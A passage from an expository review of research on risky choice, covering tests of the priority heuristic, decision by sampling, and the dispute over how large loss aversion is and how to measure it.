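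Overall, 52.6% of choices agreed with the heuristic, about what chance would produce. Random answering can't explain this, because the students largely agreed with one another. Restricting the analysis to pairs with nearly equal expected values raised the figure only to 52.9%. The bets were hypothetical, but so were those in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems, on which the heuristic had scored 14 out of 14.

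### Time and attention

The heuristic also implies that people take longer to choose when they have to go through more reasons. Brandstätter and colleagues tested this on 121 students at the University of Linz, who each made 40 choices. With two-outcome gambles, the median time was 9.3 seconds when the first reason should have been enough and 10.1 seconds when all three were needed. With five outcomes, the medians were 10.3 and 11.8 seconds. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant for losses or when the gambles' expected values were far apart.

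This difference could also arise without the heuristic, because people may decide faster when they have a clear preference. Brandstätter and colleagues had found larger majorities on problems that the heuristic settles at the first reason, so those problems may have been easier whatever method people used to choose.

In *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008) recorded what people looked at. Participants often moved between an outcome and its own probability, as someone multiplying the two would. The heuristic did explain some of the variation in attention to outcomes. Of 28 tests, 11 favoured it, 3 went against it and 14 were not significant.

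Johnson and colleagues divided the number of moves between an outcome and its probability by the number of moves between the same feature of the two gambles, and took a ratio above 1 as a sign of weighing. Brandstätter and colleagues replied that someone who goes through one gamble and then the other makes four moves of the first kind for every one of the second, a ratio of 4, while someone who only compares the gambles has a ratio of .5. They therefore put the dividing line halfway between the two, at 2.25. People must also read the numbers before they can compare them. If the count includes this reading, the heuristic itself implies a ratio of 2 when the first reason is enough and 1.25 when people need all three.

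This answer assumes that people begin by reading one whole gamble and then the other. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013) kept this assumption and worked out exact predictions for both theories. The team included all three inventors of the heuristic. In the first experiment, 40 students clicked on boxes to reveal the amounts and probabilities in 24 problems.

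| Share of all moves | Weighing and adding | Priority heuristic | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between an outcome and its probability | 57% | 42–50% | 35–38% |
| Between the same feature of the two gambles | 14% | 25–33% | 23–26% |

The heuristic came closer on both measures, but it did worse at predicting how often people opened each box. They opened slightly fewer boxes when the heuristic required more reasons, and they looked at maximum outcomes more often than minimum ones, which neither theory predicts. How often they opened a box seemed to depend on the numbers, since they returned more often to outcomes that differed a lot between the gambles.

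Earlier studies, including Glöckner and Betsch's *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?* (2008), had found much more movement within gambles. Glöckner and Betsch ran three studies to test the heuristic against prospect theory, and argued that people do not direct their attention in the order the heuristic requires. Pachur and colleagues suggest that the displays in the earlier studies were partly responsible for the movement within gambles, because they grouped each outcome with its probability or drew a line between the gambles. If so, a display without such grouping could just as easily encourage comparison between gambles, and neither set of records shows how people would search if the display did not influence them.

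### The adaptive toolbox

The general defence of the heuristic is that it is only one of several simple rules in an "adaptive toolbox", which people use for different kinds of problem. Brandstätter and colleagues propose that people first look for an option that is clearly better on one feature and not clearly worse on any other, and turn to the priority heuristic only if the features conflict. On this view, if the heuristic fails to predict choices on one kind of problem, that shows only that people used another rule.

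Birnbaum objects that the toolbox "cannot in principle be refuted", but particular versions of it can be. To show that people used a different heuristic, a researcher would have to name it, and the conditions under which people use it, before the experiment. People's choices and their search for information should then both change when those conditions do. Fiedler asks for much the same, and questions the existing condition that expected values be similar. He doubts that people who must first judge whether expected values are similar would then ignore that judgement and go through three further steps. Brandstätter and colleagues answer that nobody needs to calculate anything, since people can quickly look for one outstanding difference.

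The second experiment by Pachur and colleagues comes closest to the required test. They chose 48 problems on which the heuristic and prospect theory made opposite predictions. In half of the problems, the two options had about the same expected value, and in the other half, one option's expected value was five to six times the other's.

| | Similar expected values | Very different expected values |
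|---|---|---|
| Choices the heuristic predicted | 62% | 25% |
| Choices prospect theory predicted | 38% | 75% |

Choices switched as the toolbox account predicts, but search changed only slightly. In the difficult problems, 22% of moves compared the gambles on a single feature, compared with 19% in the easy ones. How often people looked at each kind of information hardly changed. All the minimum outcomes in this experiment were zero, so the heuristic's first step never decided a choice. Fiedler's bets did test that step, and there the heuristic failed even when expected values were similar. Similar expected values are therefore not enough for people to use the heuristic, and its defenders have not yet said what else is needed.

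### Curves without weighing

Someone who uses the heuristic does not weight probabilities, but their choices can look as if they came from prospect theory's curves. Suppose they choose between a gamble that pays 100 with probability p and its expected value for sure. If p is at least .10, the sure amount is at least 10, which is enough to settle the choice at step 1, so they take it. If p is lower, neither the minimum gains nor their probabilities differ enough, so they choose the gamble for its higher maximum gain. A researcher who assumed a straight value function would conclude that this person overweights probabilities below .10 and underweights higher ones. This pattern resembles the weighting function Tversky and Kahneman estimated.

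Prospect theory can thus fit people's choices well even if they decide by a quite different process. It may still predict choices better than the priority heuristic. Pachur and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory outperformed the heuristic when Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur tried to predict the choices of individuals instead of majorities.

In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published an experiment covering almost 10,000 choice problems, far more than earlier data sets, and used neural networks to search for the theory that best predicted the results. In the most accurate models, the value of one gamble could depend on the other gamble on offer. That counts against prospect theory's assumption that people value each option on its own, but it doesn't imply that they decide on a single reason, as the priority heuristic claims. The best model that was still simple enough to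 interpret multiplied values by decision weights and added the results, as prospect theory does, but switched between different value and weighting curves depending on the problem.

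## Decision by sampling: valuing amounts by rank, and the dispute over loss aversion

In decision by sampling, people value an amount of money by comparing it with other amounts that come to mind, rather than on a fixed scale as in prospect theory and regret theory. The amount's value is the share of those other amounts that it exceeds. Stewart gives the example of a gain of £12. If the other amounts in mind are £1, £5, £33, £45 and £82, then £12 is larger than two of the five and has a value of 2/5. How much larger or smaller the other amounts are does not affect this value.

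Stewart, Chater and Brown based the theory on abilities that people use for many other tasks. People are good at saying which of two sounds or lights is stronger, but poor at estimating the strength of one on its own. They are also good at keeping track of how often things happen. In the theory, people judge an amount by comparing it with others, drawn partly from the current choice and partly from long-term memory, and they judge probabilities in the same way.

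In decision by sampling, people compare a gamble's amounts and probabilities with a sample of others, which may have nothing to do with that gamble. In some other experiments on risky choice, participants aren't told the amounts and probabilities and learn about a gamble by repeatedly drawing outcomes from it, which researchers also call "sampling".

### Where the curves come from

If people value amounts by rank, the shape of the value function should depend on which amounts they come across. Stewart, Chater and Brown used about 320,000 payments into current accounts at a large British bank as a rough record of everyday gains. Small payments were far more common than large ones, so raising an amount from £50 to £150 moves it past many other payments, while raising it from £1,050 to £1,150 moves it past few. The curve of rank against amount therefore rises steeply and then flattens, like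 prospect theory's value function. Up to about £1,500, its exponent is roughly .47, lower than Tversky and Kahneman's .88 but within the range of estimates from other data sets.

Payments out of the accounts were mostly small too, which produces a similar curve for losses. Small payments out were also more common than small payments in, so a small loss has a higher percentile rank among losses than an equal gain has among gains. This produces loss aversion without a multiplier such as λ.

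For probabilities, the researchers counted phrases that express likelihood in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and matched each phrase to the number people take it to mean. Phrases near the extremes, such as "never" and "always", were much more frequent than those in the middle, such as "possible". A probability therefore passes more phrases as it rises from zero or approaches 1 than as it moves through the middle. The curve of its rank against its size is steep at both ends and flatter between them, as in prospect theory.

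Impressively, curves like these can come from data that contain no choices between gambles. But bank payments and common phrases are only stand-ins for what people remember. When Stewart used the full range of payments, the exponent fell to .11 and all amounts above about £10,000 had nearly the same value, which can't be right for someone buying a house. Stewart replies that people compare house prices with other large sums, not with the price of a coffee. That is plausible, but the theory must then also explain which amounts come to mind.

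In *Decision by sampling implements efficient coding of psychoeconomic functions* (2018), Rahul Bhui and Samuel Gershman proposed that valuing amounts by rank is a form of efficient coding, meaning that it makes the best use of a limited capacity to represent information. Suppose a person can distinguish only ten levels of value. If the levels were evenly spaced up to £10,000, nearly all everyday sums would fall into the lowest one and seem equally good. Ranking spreads the amounts people encounter evenly across the levels. This makes ranking a sensible method, but it is not evidence that people use it.

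### Counting comparisons

In 2008 Stewart and Simpson turned the theory into a process model of choice. Here is how it might begin on the second choice of the 1979 pair, between a 20% chance of £4,000 and a 25% chance of £3,000:

1. Pick one of the gambles at random, and then one of its amounts or probabilities. Suppose this is the £3,000.
2. Pick another amount to compare it with, which is equally likely to come from the choice itself or from memory. Suppose this is a remembered £2,000.
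3. Compare the two. The £3,000 is larger, so the comparison is favourable.
4. Add a point to the tally of the gamble that offers the £3,000. An unfavourable comparison adds nothing.
5. If one gamble is ahead by a set number of points, choose it. Otherwise, start again.

When people compare probabilities, they take account of what each one is a probability of, so a 25% chance of £3,000 beats an 80% chance of nothing. The chance of choosing gamble A over gamble B is:

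1 / (1 + ((1 − d)/d)^T)

Here d is the share of points that go to A, and T is the lead needed to end the process. If A receives 55% of the points and the required lead is five, the person chooses A about 73% of the time.

How quickly a gamble collects points depends on the average rank of all its amounts and probabilities. In the first choice, the 4,000 gamble has two weak entries, a payment of zero and the probability of receiving it, while the sure 3,000 has none. In the second choice, both gambles have these entries, so the 3,000 option loses its advantage. Stewart reports that the model correctly predicts the majority preference in both choices, and in all 16 of the Kahneman and Tversky problems to which Stewart and Simpson applied it. The predicted and observed percentages were highly correlated (r² = .87), and the model had no free parameters.

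Surprisingly, the model adds information about amounts and probabilities instead of multiplying them. Stewart explains its success by comparing it to a simplified statistical formula that keeps the direction of each factor's effect but ignores its exact weight. Such formulas often predict nearly as well as the originals, so the model's good fit is partly what one would expect from a rough approximation to expected utility theory. The priority heuristic also does well on the 1979 problems, so those problems can't settle how people choose.

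Birnbaum's choices between safer and riskier gambles are harder for the counting model to explain. It can't account for why preferences shifted with the chance of the better prize, because comparisons of probability should have helped both gambles in a pair equally.

### Experiments that change the sample

Decision by sampling predicts that an experimenter can change the value of an amount by changing the other amounts people see. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the origin of utility, weighting, and discounting functions*, tested this by giving two groups gambles with different sets of prizes:

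- Mostly small: £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500.
- Mostly large: £10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500.

In the first set, £200 is larger than four of the five other prizes, while in the second, £310 is larger than only one. When the researchers fitted expected utility theory to the choices, the first group's utility curve rose steeply and then flattened, while the second group's was closer to a straight line. This difference was in the predicted direction, but the second curve did not bend as far as it would if participants had ranked prizes only against others in the experiment. Stewart attributes the shortfall to the everyday amounts that participants also had in memory.

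Alempaki, Canic and colleagues (2019), in *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes*, explained these results differently. They called their project a "quasi-adversarial collaboration" because the seven economists and psychologists, including Stewart, were committed to the competing theories to different degrees, and several had begun work on the question separately. They reanalysed five original experiments and ran 14 new ones. In seven of eight close replications, the curves again differed in the predicted way.

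Four further experiments removed the supposed cause by mixing choices from both sets together, with nothing to show participants which set a choice came from. Each participant therefore had a single sample of amounts or probabilities, for which decision by sampling predicts a single curve. But when the researchers separated the choices afterwards and fitted a curve to each set, the usual difference appeared. Comparing choices without relying on fitted curves showed no sign of the effect.

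Alempaki and colleagues used simulations to show that the fitting itself could produce the difference. If people do not choose exactly as the fitted model assumes, the mismatch distorts the estimated curve in a way that depends on which gambles the experimenter used. Different curves are therefore poor evidence that people valued the amounts differently.

Some earlier evidence avoids this problem because it consists of people's choices rather than fitted curves. Stewart and Reimers gave participants eight choices, then one between a 30% chance of 100 points and a 40% chance of 75 points. For one group, the earlier choices used probabilities from 10% to 60% and amounts from 75 to 100 points. The two probabilities in the final choice were therefore next to each other in rank, while the two amounts were the lowest and highest the group had seen. Most of this group chose the 30% chance of 100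 points. For the other group, the earlier choices put the two amounts next to each other in rank and made the two probabilities the lowest and highest, and most chose the 40% chance of 75 points. Earlier choices can evidently affect a preference, but the researchers tested only one pair of gambles, which they chose to make the effect as visible as possible.

### Making loss aversion disappear

The best-known test of decision by sampling concerns loss aversion. Suppose an experiment includes gains of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and losses of 5, 10, 15 and 20. A gain of 20 is larger than only one of the other gains, but a loss of 20 is larger than all the other losses. An even chance of winning or losing 20 therefore looks bad. If the experimenter swaps the two sets, 20 becomes the largest gain and the second-smallest loss, and the same bet looks good.

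Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, noticed that a well-known 2007 study, which found a λ of 1.93, had used gains of up to $40 but losses of only up to $20. If people judge amounts by rank, a $10 loss in that experiment should weigh as much as a $20 gain, which would produce a λ of about 2.

They therefore varied the ranges. In their first experiment, 358 people recruited online accepted or rejected each of 64 hypothetical bets with an even chance of a gain or a loss. The gains ranged from $6 to $20 or from $12 to $40, and so did the losses. A second experiment repeated this exactly with new participants. In a later laboratory experiment with slightly different ranges, each of 88 people played one bet for a tenth of the stated amounts if they had accepted it. The table shows the median λ in each condition.

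| Highest gain and highest loss | λ expected from ranks | First experiment | Exact repeat | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 and $20 | 2 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| $20 and $20 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | – |
| $40 and $40 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| $20 and $40 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Loss aversion almost disappeared when the ranges were equal, and λ fell slightly below 1 when the losses had the wider range. This reversal was much weaker than ranks alone would imply. In another experiment, Walasek and Stewart made one range three times as large as the other. λ was 2.28 when the gains had the wider range and 1.01 when the losses did, so there was no reversal.

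### The dispute over λ

André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, objected that the conditions contained different bets. This can distort the λ estimates, which were based on the assumption that value rises in a straight line. Suppose someone weights gains and losses equally but values each amount by its square root. Their value curve is flatter on average between $12 and $40 than between $6 and $20, so a straight-line fit would give them a λ of about 1.4 when gains have the wider range and about 0.7 when losses do, even though their preferences are the same in both conditions. When André and de Langhe used only bets that appeared in every condition, they found no difference in λ.

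Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced*, agreed that the original comparison was wrong. But they pointed out that the ranges had a large effect on how often people accepted those shared bets, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. They argued that estimates of λ don't show this difference because they are too unreliable. They randomly split a large set of choices from another study in two and estimated each person's λ separately from each half. People's rankings in one half were almost unrelated to their rankings in the other. They concluded that it is "futile" to estimate λ from choices of this kind.

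That supports the effect of context, but not the original claim about loss aversion. A person may reject an even bet because losses weigh more than gains or because they dislike gambling whatever the amounts, and acceptance rates can't separate the two. André and de Langhe also found that rejections of the shared bets rose with the stakes at the same rate in every condition, which suggests that the ranges did not change how heavily losses weighed. Their rejoinder, *How (Not) to Test Theory With Data*, argued that researchers should look for results that only one theory predicts, and repair a flawed experiment instead of reinterpreting it.

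Acceptance rates have another possible explanation. A reviewer of the original study had suggested that participants might simply accept about half of the bets. Walasek and Stewart showed that this habit would not distort λ, but it would alter acceptance rates. Someone who accepts the better half will reject an even bet when most of the others are favourable, and accept it when most are unfavourable. That person compares whole bets with one another rather than ranking gains against gains and losses against losses.

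In *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses*, Walasek and Stewart (2018) tested whether rank matters separately from range. In the earlier experiments, the amounts were evenly spaced, so rank and range always changed together. This time, the highest and lowest amounts stayed the same, but some participants saw mostly small gains and large losses, while others saw mostly large gains and small losses. Walasek and Stewart estimated the proportion of all possible combinations of gain and loss that each person would accept, instead of estimating λ.

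If participants had compared amounts only with others in the experiment, the two groups should have differed by 54 percentage points. In three experiments they differed by 8, 11.5 and 7 points. The effect was no larger when the full set of amounts stayed on screen, and people who remembered the amounts better did not respond differently. Changing the range instead had an effect of about 8 points, rather than the predicted 50, and did not reverse loss aversion. When Walasek and Stewart applied the new measure to their earlier data, they found larger effects of 18 to 26 points, but a clear reversal in only one of the four experiments.

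They suggest that everyday amounts in memory dilute the effect, or that people sometimes compare gains with losses. Either could be true, but nobody measured these other comparisons, so the theory predicts only the direction of the effect, not its size. The better-half habit predicts the same direction, because an even bet is one of the better bets offered when most gains are small and most losses are large.

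### How large is loss aversion?

Other researchers argue that people are generally loss averse. In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) studied 17,720 people in five samples, including more than 3,000 millionaires. They found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience, though weaker among people who knew more about what they were choosing. In one task, participants could accept or reject coin tosses with a possible gain of €6 and a possible loss of between €2 and €7. The researchers calculated λ by dividing 6 by the smallest loss that a person refused.

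The list contained four losses below €6 and only one above €6, so a loss of €6 ranked near the top. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, repeated the task online with dollars, and only 23% of participants accepted an even bet of $6. With a balanced list of losses ($4, $5, $6, $7 and $8), 51% accepted that bet. When participants saw the bets in random order and chose whether to accept or reject them, the average λ was 1.32 with the original list and 1.00 with the balanced one.

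Decision by sampling would predict this, but lopsided lists also inflate λ more simply, by making random answers look like loss aversion. In another task that Mrkva and colleagues used, people could win $100 or lose $10, $25, $50 or $100. Zeif and Yechiam calculated that someone who answered at random would appear to have an average λ of 3.47.

Balanced lists did not remove loss aversion for larger sums. Across five studies, Zeif and Yechiam found an average λ of 1.16 when losses averaged $40, and 1.54 for amounts such as $100. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, dispute the claim that loss aversion vanishes for small sums. They argue that studies reporting this define loss aversion in a way that may confound it with the curvature of the value function and probability weighting.

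Two meta-analyses produced very different estimates of the average λ. In 2018 Walasek, Mullett and Stewart put it at 1.31, and only 6 of the 19 studies they included found significant loss aversion. In 2021 Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai, Ferdinand Vieider and Colin Camerer estimated that it lies between 1.8 and 2.1. Zeif and Yechiam attribute the gap to differences in the studies included, the tasks and the versions of prospect theory used to calculate λ. Brown and colleagues covered a much broader literature with more lenient rules for inclusion. If λ depends as much on the list of bets as these experiments suggest, researchers cannot treat either average as a constant across tasks.
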